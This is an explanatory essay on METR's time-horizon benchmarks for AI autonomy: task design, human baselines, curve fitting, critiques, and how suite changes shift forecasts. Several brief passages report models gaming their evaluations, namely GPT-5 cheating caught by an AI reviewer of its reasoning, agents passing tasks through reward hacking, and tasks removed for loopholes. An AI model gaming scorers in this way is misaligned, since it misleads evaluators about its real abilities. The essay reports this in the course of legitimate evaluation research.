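# How the choice of benchmark tasks shapes forecasts of AI autonomy

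## What an autonomy benchmark measures and what its designers choose

An autonomy benchmark is a set of tasks for testing how much work an AI system can do without human help. In pre-deployment evaluation, developers and outside evaluators run these tests before a company releases a new model or uses it widely internally, to learn whether the model has abilities that call for extra safeguards while there is still time to add them. Forecasters plot the scores of successive models against their release dates and extend the line to estimate when AI might be able to do a month of work alone. Both the safety assessment and the forecast depend on the task suite, the fixed set of tasks that every model attempts, and on how its designers timed and scored those tasks.

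The best-known benchmark of this sort comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's main worry, its researcher David Rein told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, is that AI systems could do so much of the work of AI research that progress becomes too fast for anyone to supervise. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before deployment, an AI reviewer read the model's reasoning and caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). More recently, Anthropic let METR see non-public evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

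### How a test runs

A language model on its own only produces text. Testers connect it to a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands, see the results and choose the next step until it submits an answer or reaches a set limit on resources. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

Each task consists of instructions, starter resources (code, data, documentation) and a scoring function, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). In one of the paper's tasks, the agent has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. Scoring is automatic, meaning that a program returns a number between 0 and 1 without human judgement. Where a task allows scores between 0 and 1, the designers set a threshold for success.

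METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on the same tasks. They have about five years of experience on average, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The time they need is the human baseline, which is 56 minutes for the conversion script. When several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so that one very slow worker has less effect on the baseline. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 and the ordinary average is 70.

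*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tracker page where METR publishes its results, describes how staff then test the agent. They first try the model on a small development set and pick a scaffold that suits it. Next they launch six independent runs on every task in the main set, around 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards, software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, where the agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scorer without doing the task as intended. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, much of it spent on restarts and broken tasks.

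### The time horizon

All this yields a long table of human times and success rates. The time horizon boils the table down to one number: the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which evaluators predict that a model will succeed half of the time. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

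$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The base-2 logarithms make each doubling of task length an equal step. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half.

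For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope *b* of 0.6 has a 35% chance of success on a two-hour task, which is one doubling above the horizon, and a 23% chance on a four-hour task. At its 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so *b* times the number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and halving 60 minutes 2.3 times gives about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. That ratio is realistic. In the later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

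Filan put to Rein a good objection to measuring difficulty in human time. People who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand need a couple of minutes to do it, and people who can solve a simple differential equation need about as long, yet the second problem is harder in some obvious sense. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out of its measure of difficulty. Models already answer questions that otherwise only specialists can, yet they still have trouble with errands. He wants to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, and human time is a rough stand-in because attempts to count actions directly have not yielded much.

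Human time is also an uneven stand-in for how difficult a task is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth that METR reports. They define the horizon as the task length at which the average success rate, over tasks drawn from a particular distribution, falls to 50%. The phrase "a two-hour model" omits that distribution, even though the same model has a different horizon when the distribution changes.

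METR keeps correcting the common misreading that a model's horizon is how long the model runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in a fraction of that time.

The horizon is also not the length of work that someone can safely hand over. The model fails half the time on tasks of that length, and Thomas Kwa writes in a January 2026 note for METR that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. On the curve in the example above, the 98% horizon would be about 40 seconds. That figure is unreliable, since Kwa estimates that measuring even a 99% horizon would take some 300 highly varied tasks in every length bracket, far more than any such suite has. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks of similar length. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon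 of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore doesn't show whether the agent can be relied on for a particular two-hour job.

A third mistake is to treat the horizon as the length of the longest task a model has completed. *METR Time Horizons*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it roughly this way just before correctly explaining the curve fit. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours.

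### What the designers decide

Before testing any model, a benchmark's designers choose the field of work, the length of the tasks, how self-contained each task is, whose time counts as the human time, what counts as success, and which tasks to exclude.

METR chose tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein told Filan it did so because these skills matter most for the dangers METR studies, developers put much of their effort into them, and a program can check the results. He conceded that a suite built around whatever developers are working on will overstate what models can do elsewhere. Horizons in other fields can differ by orders of magnitude.

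The length of the tasks limits the range a benchmark can measure. If a model passes nearly every task, the suite is saturated and the results no longer constrain the top of the curve. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the suite it introduced in January 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses a successor suite that adds much longer tasks. Designers also have to decide what "long" means. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. It wants work in which each step depends on the result of the last, such as debugging a system where every fix exposes another fault.

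Real work also depends on context, the unwritten knowledge that an experienced employee brings to a task. A maintainer fixing a bug remembers earlier bugs in the same package, knows the code, and knows whether her employer wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. Benchmark tasks mostly leave this context out, because a stranger has to be able to do them. METR therefore advises people to think of its two-hour tasks as taking two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

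The measured length of a task therefore depends heavily on whom the designers time. When METR tried agents on a few jobs from its own code base, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Smaller conventions also affect the measured times. METR drops failed attempts because, it says, people fail for irrelevant reasons such as boredom or an unfamiliar tool. Kwa notes that the times would be longer if a failure after five hours counted as evidence that the task takes more than five. Using the ordinary average would raise them by about 25%. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks in the January 2026 suite and used an expert's figure instead.

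If every human completion time in the suite is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time (the period in which the best models' horizon doubles) does not change. This is a strength of the method, and it is why Kwa trusts the slope of the trend more than any single model's value. An error that grows with task length, however, does distort the doubling time. Most of the longest tasks have no measured baseline, and those tasks determine how fast the newest models seem to be improving.

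The main scoring decision is whether a program checks the work or a person judges whether it is good enough to use. METR's main suites up to early 2026 used only programs for scoring, and agents did substantially worse when METR scored a sample of their work holistically.

The last and least visible choice is which tasks to include. Some benchmark builders keep only the questions that the best current models get wrong, which guarantees that scores start low and leaves room for them to rise steeply. METR did not do this, and it made sure that a human had completed each of its original tasks at least once. But Kwa admits that he and his colleagues mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two, and that this may bias the selection. The suite also excludes any work that nobody can write a program to score.

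### Why realistic tasks cost more

METR uses "messiness" for the features of real work that clean test tasks lack, such as unclear goals, changing conditions and mistakes with serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tasks rarely come with automatic scoring and often involve other people or agents, limited resources, a changing environment and a need for high reliability. Each of these features takes a lot of work to build into a test.

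Rein told Filan that creating tasks was the hardest and most expensive part of the work, ahead of paying people to attempt them. Designers can use a job that somebody has already done instead of inventing one, but they still have to recreate its surroundings so that an agent or a person new to the job can start from the same point every time. They then have to time people doing the tasks. Rein roughly recalled that these baselines cost somewhere between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars for METR's main set of tasks. In METR's first suite, 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so getting one usable time took about two attempts. If a task takes weeks, each attempt means paying a specialist for weeks.

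Each new model requires another round of running and scoring. If a task includes a colleague who answers questions, somebody has to play the colleague in each run, or the designers have to simulate one and justify the simulation. If an expert has to judge the results and needs one hour per attempt, a thousand runs take a thousand hours to score, about six months of full-time work, for one model. A scoring program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same attempt the same score each time.

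A designer with a fixed budget must choose between many clean tasks and a few messy ones. Many clean tasks give a precise measurement, but not of ordinary work, which is what people want to know about. A few messy tasks come closer to ordinary work, but they leave wide error bars and arguments about every score. More money eases this trade-off between realism and measurability but does not remove it, because competent people disagree about whether real work went well, and that is part of what makes it messy.

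Training makes the bias worse. Developers train their models on problems whose answers a program can check, and any task a program can grade can be used this way. Kwa concludes that a gradable task will tend to overstate real-world ability unless METR can build more realistic settings than the AI companies build for themselves, "which is hard".

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clearly defined tasks, though he credits METR with recognizing the problem. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong. A benchmark that overstates every model's ability equally can still show how fast models improve, but this depends on whether the overstatement stays the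 same from year to year.

### How the mix sets the level and the trend

An example with invented numbers shows how the mix of tasks affects the measured horizon. Suppose a model has a 4-hour horizon on clean tasks and a 30-minute horizon on messy ones, with the same slope of 0.6 on both. If designers build a suite with half its tasks from each group, and the same spread of lengths in both halves, the suite's horizon is about 85 minutes, the geometric mean of the two. At that length the model succeeds on 71% of the clean tasks and 29% of the messy ones, which averages to 50%.

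If the clean horizon doubles every 4 months and the messy one every 8, the first gains a quarter of a doubling each month and the second an eighth. The mixed suite gains the average, three sixteenths, so its horizon doubles about every 5.3 months.

| Invented example | Clean tasks only | Messy tasks only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon today | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
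| Horizon after two years | 256 hours | 4 hours | 32 hours |
| Months until the horizon reaches 167 hours (a month of work) | 22 | 67 | 37 |

All three columns cover the same models, so the choice of tasks alone moves the date of a one-month horizon by almost four years. A suite with three quarters clean tasks would put today's horizon at about two and a half hours instead of 85 minutes. The mixed figure also gets harder to interpret over time. After two years, when the mixed horizon reaches 32 hours, the model's 50% success rate at that length is an average of 86% on clean tasks and 14% on messy ones.

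Most of the lag in the table comes from the difference in growth rates. If the time horizon on messy work also doubled every 4 months, it would trail the horizon on clean work by a constant 12 months, and a forecaster could just add a year. With the slower doubling time, the lag starts at two years and keeps growing. Kwa and colleagues found some evidence for equal growth rates when they sorted their longer tasks by messiness. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on both groups. However, every task in that comparison had an automatic scorer, and Rein mentioned a colleague who, partly for that reason, would not call any of them messy.

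## METR's first suite of timed software tasks

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 with TH1, a suite of 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues wanted to compare models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the agents of 2025 on one scale. Every existing benchmark was either so easy that new models passed everything or so hard that old models failed everything. They therefore combined three sets of tasks, with individual tasks taking a person from about a second to about 30 hours.

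### The tasks

The largest set comes from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's own benchmark of work in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), a paper that reuses the public part of HCAST, counts 189 tasks in 78 families, which are groups of similar tasks such as crosswords of different sizes. TH1 includes 97 HCAST tasks from 46 families. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task starts with a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. The agent has to make it 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without breaking anything. METR did not try to make HCAST as hard as possible. Someone with a few years' experience in the field could do most of the tasks, and every task can be done by typing commands.

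RE-Bench adds seven research engineering tasks, each meant to take an expert eight hours. On Filan's podcast, AXRP, Rein described one in which the agent receives a language model with a scrambled embedding table, which normally turns pieces of text into numbers the model can process. The agent has to work out how the table was scrambled and restore as much of the model's performance as it can. A program then measures how well the repaired model predicts ordinary web text.

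The remaining 66 tasks, the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and the answer is "credentials.txt". Others involve completing a word of code or doing simple arithmetic. METR's staff wrote 71 of these tasks before running any model on them, then dropped those that more than one human tester had failed.

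The early part of the trend depends entirely on the SWAA tasks, even though they look trivial. GPT-2 could not hold enough text to work with METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on all the longer tasks. GPT-3 attempted those tasks and also scored zero. GPT-2's horizon therefore depends only on the one-step SWAA questions, of which it got 40% right. GPT-3 got 65% of them right, and every later model in the paper's table of results got at least 95%. Almost all the information about those later models comes from HCAST and RE-Bench. Horizons are hard to measure in the gap between the longest SWAA tasks and the bulk of HCAST, which starts at around four minutes.

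When fitting the curve, METR weights each task by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine crosswords therefore counts as three tasks, which stops a large family from dominating the result.

### How METR timed people

Witkin, drawing on METR's paper on HCAST, reports that 140 engineers made 563 attempts at the benchmark's tasks. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. The engineers worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and voices to catch cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

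METR timed the three sets of tasks differently. The length of an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If nobody succeeded under test conditions, METR estimated the length from informal trial runs and from similar tasks. RE-Bench has no completion times because people had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR recorded every task as eight hours long. It set the pass mark at the average score of those who had spent between seven and nine hours. They were allowed AI tools, so the pass mark may be too high. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a special web app, because the usual setup can add tens of seconds, far more than a two-second task takes. Timing started only after they had read the general instructions.

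METR leaves out failed attempts partly because its payment scheme distorted them. Contractors could often earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving on to another task, so a failure might be weak evidence of how hard the task was. But leaving out failures biases METR's estimates of how long tasks take downwards. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst for the longer tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. If so, METR understated the newest models' horizons, and perhaps the pace of progress too.

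METR also calculated a time horizon for the human testers, as if they were models. It was about 1.5 hours, well below the roughly eight hours one might expect given that METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low, for the reasons above, and advise against comparing it with the models' figures.

### The result in March 2025

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues reported in their announcement that models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks under 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks over about 4 hours. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds. An exponential curve fitted the data very well, unlike a straight line.

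Kwa and colleagues extended this trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often become useful after about that long, so an AI that could do a month's work might be able to learn the unwritten background of a job as a new hire does. A month is 200 times as long as 50 minutes, or about 7.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes about four and a half years, which matches the paper's central estimate of mid-2029. The introduction gives a range from late 2028 to early 2031, while the discussion gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The trend in 2024 and 2025 alone looked faster and would have moved the date to about 2027, but it relied on only seven models.

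These figures are now out of date. By January 2026, when METR replaced the suite, it was reporting a horizon of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. TH1 still matters because it established the method and because most of the arguments over that method were about TH1.

### Do messier tasks change the picture?

Kwa and colleagues said from the start that their forecast held only if the results carried over to real software work. To test this, they listed 16 features that make real work harder than a clean test, such as having no way to check an answer before submitting it, or an environment that changes even if the agent does nothing. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score was the number of features marked.

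The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The paper estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points from what a task's length alone would predict. An agent would therefore do almost 40 points worse on one of the messiest tasks than on an average task of the same length. However, among tasks under an hour, success rates rose by the same 40 percentage points in the messier half and the cleaner half between January 2023 and May 2025.

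Witkin argues that METR should have made the messier half its main result, since no model in the original graph scored above 30% on it. The argument has some merit because the messier half is closer to real work. But messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer, so length explains some of the difference. The researchers also acknowledge that their list of messiness features favours those they already expected to trouble current models, which would exaggerate the effect.

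The more important limit is the narrow range of messiness. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that few if any of the tasks involve dealing with other people. Comparing clean tasks with slightly messy ones gives decent evidence that a little mess lowers performance without changing the rate of improvement. It can't show what happens at messiness scores of 9 to 15, where a lot of professional work probably sits.

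### Two checks that turn on the clock

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and requests from software projects on GitHub. Annotators had sorted its tasks into four groups by estimated time, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. Horizons on this benchmark doubled in under three months, much faster than on METR's own tasks. Six models had results on both sets of tasks.

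| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the time horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and almost 6 times on SWE-bench Verified. The models are the same, so the difference must come from the tasks or how they were timed.

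The way the tasks were timed seems to explain much of it. The annotators estimated how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code, but METR's contractors had no such preparation. On four tasks marked as under 15 minutes, the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, while the analysis had counted these tasks as about 4 minutes each. On two tasks marked as one to four hours, the estimates were about right. The SWE-bench estimates are therefore much too low for short tasks but roughly correct for longer ones. Weak models, which can only do the short tasks, get horizons that are too low, and the trend comes out too steep. The sample is only six tasks, but this is a real example of a timing convention changing the slope.

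For the remaining check, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from an internal METR repository, split one of them in two, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The repository's maintainers reviewed the results as they would a colleague's work. Outside contractors also tried four of the issues. They needed 81, 69 and 93 minutes for three issues that had each taken a maintainer 5 minutes. The fourth had taken a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on it and produced a fix that was not ready to merge.

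The models' success rates roughly matched the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. One of the 5-minute jobs was to add simple comments across ten Python files, and no model managed it in about 30 tries. For a model, this was much closer to a 93-minute task. But the contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools ("what is DVC?"), while the models knew the tools but lost track of how the code base fitted together.

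If maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster on every task, using their times instead of the contractors' would push back the forecast date for any given time horizon by 16 to 29 months, assuming the seven-month doubling time.

### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2025), in *The latest AI scaling graph*, liked METR's tasks and singled out one about matching payments across currencies and time zones, which has a 3,000-word specification and takes an expert almost 24 hours. But they thought it made no sense to rank tasks by how long people take, as the graph's vertical axis does. The time needed to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. Marcus and Davis suggested that GPT-4 would get half the tasks right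 in each of two reasonable sets, one with an average human time of 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, so its four-minute horizon would be an accident of which tasks METR selected.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an online essay from the same year, gives a similar example. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it is doubtful that this makes Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard.

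Some of METR's own results support this criticism. In one HCAST task, the agent looks through a folder of documents for a particular fact. METR made a messier version with meaningless file and folder names and a vaguer question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the report had a slightly different name, and guessed. When the question didn't include the phrase, o1 searched more widely.

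Models also tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. After Kwa and colleagues removed the effect of length, the models' results still had an average correlation of 0.38, so something other than human time makes some tasks hard for all of them. The method seems to fail outright on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price ought to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa writes in his January 2026 note for METR that he still doesn't know why it isn't one here.

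Marcus and Davis are right that the level of the time horizon always depends on the set of tasks, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, but they go too far in concluding that the graph can't support meaningful predictions. The method requires longer tasks to be harder on average within the suite, not every long task to be harder than every short one. The fall from almost 100% success at 4 minutes to under 10% at 4 hours is strong evidence that longer tasks are harder on average. Shannon and Amundsen make a good case against comparing across fields, but TH1 mostly stays within one field.

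The slope is more vulnerable to error if the relationship between task time and difficulty changes along the scale, as Nguyen and Fithian found. Difficulty is roughly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a forecaster who looked only at the months in which models crossed that range would overestimate progress in the months that followed.

Marcus and Davis ended by lamenting the decline of peer review. Kwa and colleagues later published their paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

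### Errors in the level

Witkin mainly objects to the sample of people METR timed. Each task had about three successful attempts, often by the same individuals, and the testers came largely from one professional network. He argues that this is far too few people to justify a claim about how long tasks take "humans". The testers also often worked outside their speciality. When METR watched recordings of 50 attempts, it found that people spent 25% to 75% of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin concludes that the human times are too long, which makes the models look better than they are.

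He also objects to paying people by the hour, since the slowest worker earns the most. This objection seems weaker than his others. Someone with more paid tasks waiting gains little by working slowly on one, and loses any chance of the speed bonus. Kwa and colleagues thought their incentives had the opposite effect and encouraged people to give up too soon.

Kwa's January note replies to critics in general, without naming any. He concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, but he thinks timing every task consistently matters more. He also warns against reading much into any single value. The uncertainty has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

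Part of the uncertainty comes from having few tasks at the lengths that mattered. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the best models were passing through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours, but the post notes that there were only six and most were cybersecurity contests. It suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its model in hacking. If so, Anthropic's caution about one dangerous skill lowered the model's overall time horizon, and training on a few such contests would raise it.

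All of these problems affect the level, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding what work to give an AI today but matters less for forecasts. According to the announcement, an error of a factor of 10 would move the predicted dates by only about two years. Changing the slope moves them much more. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving the horizon would delay the one-month mark by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

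### Errors in the slope

For this reason, Kwa mainly defends the slope. He writes that the most important numbers were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the date when the time horizon reaches a month, and he thinks the paper did well on both. He acknowledges that, to save money, the team did only enough work to establish the trend, which left too little data for many finer questions.

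Witkin answers that the slope is reliable only if the errors are the same for every task, and he thinks they aren't. One of his reasons is contamination: solutions to some tasks are online, so models may have seen them in training. METR itself says this applies to about a third of HCAST. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 task families in TH1, and he found public solutions for 11 of them and public task descriptions for another 10. Contamination probably raises the level of the trend, but it steepens the trend only if newer models have memorized more of the solutions than older ones did. That is plausible, but Witkin doesn't show it. Kwa's note doesn't discuss contamination.

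Witkin also expects that timing properly matched experts would shorten the long tasks much more than the short ones, which would compress the top of the scale and make progress look slower. The little evidence within HCAST suggests the reverse. Reading the instructions takes up a large share of a ten-minute task but hardly any of an eight-hour one. On METR's internal issues, the contractors were 14 to 19 times slower than the maintainers on the 5-minute jobs but only about 6 times slower on the 20-minute one. If that pattern held more widely, using experts' times would make the trend steeper, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. But this compares only four jobs, so I wouldn't put much weight on it in either direction.

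Combining SWAA with HCAST poses a bigger risk to the long-run slope, because SWAA times exclude the time people spend getting oriented and HCAST times include it. Suppose the SWAA times are right and all the longer times are five times too long. The horizon would then have risen from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 10 minutes instead of 50, which is 8.2 doublings instead of 10.6. The doubling time would be nine months instead of seven, and the month-long horizon would be about seven and a half years away instead of four and a half. However, Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate trend to the models of 2023 to 2025 without any SWAA tasks, and it was no slower. The horizon doubled every 172 days, compared with 207 days for the full period, though the margins of error on the shorter trend are wide.

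As Witkin says, the shaded band on METR's graph doesn't account for errors in the human times. In a separate test in the paper, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's length by a random factor, based on how much people's times really varied, and the forecast hardly changed. Random errors mostly cancel out over many tasks, but the test can't rule out an error that all the long tasks share. Kwa argues that even a shared error would not change the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, though he accepts that it could matter over shorter periods. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that errors in the estimated times of the long tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

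Kwa's concession about task selection may be the most damaging to the slope. If designers mostly write tasks that models might manage within a year or two, the long tasks in the suite will be ones that suit AI. The suite would include an eight-hour job of speeding up a program, because success is easy to measure and models are already improving at it, but not an eight-hour job of finding out what a customer really wants. When the next models pass the long tasks, their horizon would then rise faster than their ability on ordinary eight-hour jobs. Neither testing more people nor using better statistics would fix this. Kwa doesn't estimate the size of the effect. To measure it, METR would have to draw tasks from ordinary work without first considering what models might soon be able to do.

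## How a changed task list changed the measured trend

In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, a larger and partly repaired task suite, and tested 14 of the 33 models it had tested earlier on it. The update is close to a natural experiment because the tasks changed while the models and the curve-fitting method stayed the same. The horizon of the best models since 2023 doubled every 165 days when measured on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one.

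### What METR changed

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The added tasks all came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the first suite, and they had since passed its quality checks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper on AI-driven growth that uses METR's task lengths, counts 157 HCAST tasks, 5 RE-Bench tasks and 66 one-step SWAA tasks in the new suite. Compared with the counts for TH1, this means METR removed 13 HCAST tasks and 2 RE-Bench tasks and kept the number of SWAA tasks the same. If all 53 updates were to the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 36 of those 162 tasks are unchanged from TH1.

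METR removed or altered tasks mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring program had errors, or an agent could easily pass by reward hacking. Of the 53 updates, 27 changed a task's definition, 13 changed its human completion time, and 13 changed both.

Repairs like these don't affect all models equally. Fixing a scoring program that wrongly rejects some correct solutions raises the scores of models that can solve the task, but not of weak models that fail it either way. Removing a task with a loophole lowers the scores only of models that found the loophole. METR's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the repairs from the effect of the added tasks, so it is hard to know how much of the new trend comes from measuring the old kind of work better.

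METR also wanted longer tasks, so it raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This gave tighter estimates for the newest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. Even so, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

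### Old and new results

| | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | none |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |

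The unchanged figure for the whole series is weaker evidence of a stable trend than it seems. METR didn't test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, because their way of calling tools would have required major changes to the scaffold. It carried over their old values and fitted one line through the old and new results. Those three points are identical in both versions, and they strongly affect the slope because they lie far from the rest. The new suite lowered the value for GPT-4, in the middle of the graph, and raised the values for the newest models. These changes mostly bend the trend line rather than change its overall slope, and METR found that a straight line fitted slightly less well than before.

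TH1.1 shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a drop of 21%. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but the rate of progress is the inverse of the doubling time, so it rose by 26%, from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. In a year, the horizon would grow 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one. Starting from Opus 4.5, the best models would reach a one-month horizon after about 28 months on the old figures and 21 on the new.

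All of these numbers predate a correction that METR made in March 2026. Its fitting program included a penalty on steep curves, which made every model's fitted success rate fall too gradually as tasks got longer. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it probably made the trend a little too steep on both suites.

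### Where the extra speed comes from

A calculation with two models shows what moved. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 986 days later. Dividing those days by the number of doublings between the two horizons gives the implied doubling time:

$$\text{TH1: } \log_2\frac{289}{5.4} = 5.74 \text{ doublings}, \quad \frac{986}{5.74} \approx 172 \text{ days}$$

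$$\text{TH1.1: } \log_2\frac{320}{3.5} = 6.51 \text{ doublings}, \quad \frac{986}{6.51} \approx 151 \text{ days}$$

The new suite adds 0.77 of a doubling over the same period. About four fifths of that (0.63) comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, and the rest (0.15) comes from the higher estimate for Opus 4.5 (the parts don't quite sum because of rounding). If METR had revised only the Opus 4.5 estimate, the implied doubling time would have been 167 days.

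The lower estimate for GPT-4 may well be right, because TH1.1 is the better-made suite. The estimate for Opus 4.5 changed by only 11%, but a reader who saw the doubling time fall from 165 to 131 days could easily have concluded that the newest models were much more capable than METR had thought.

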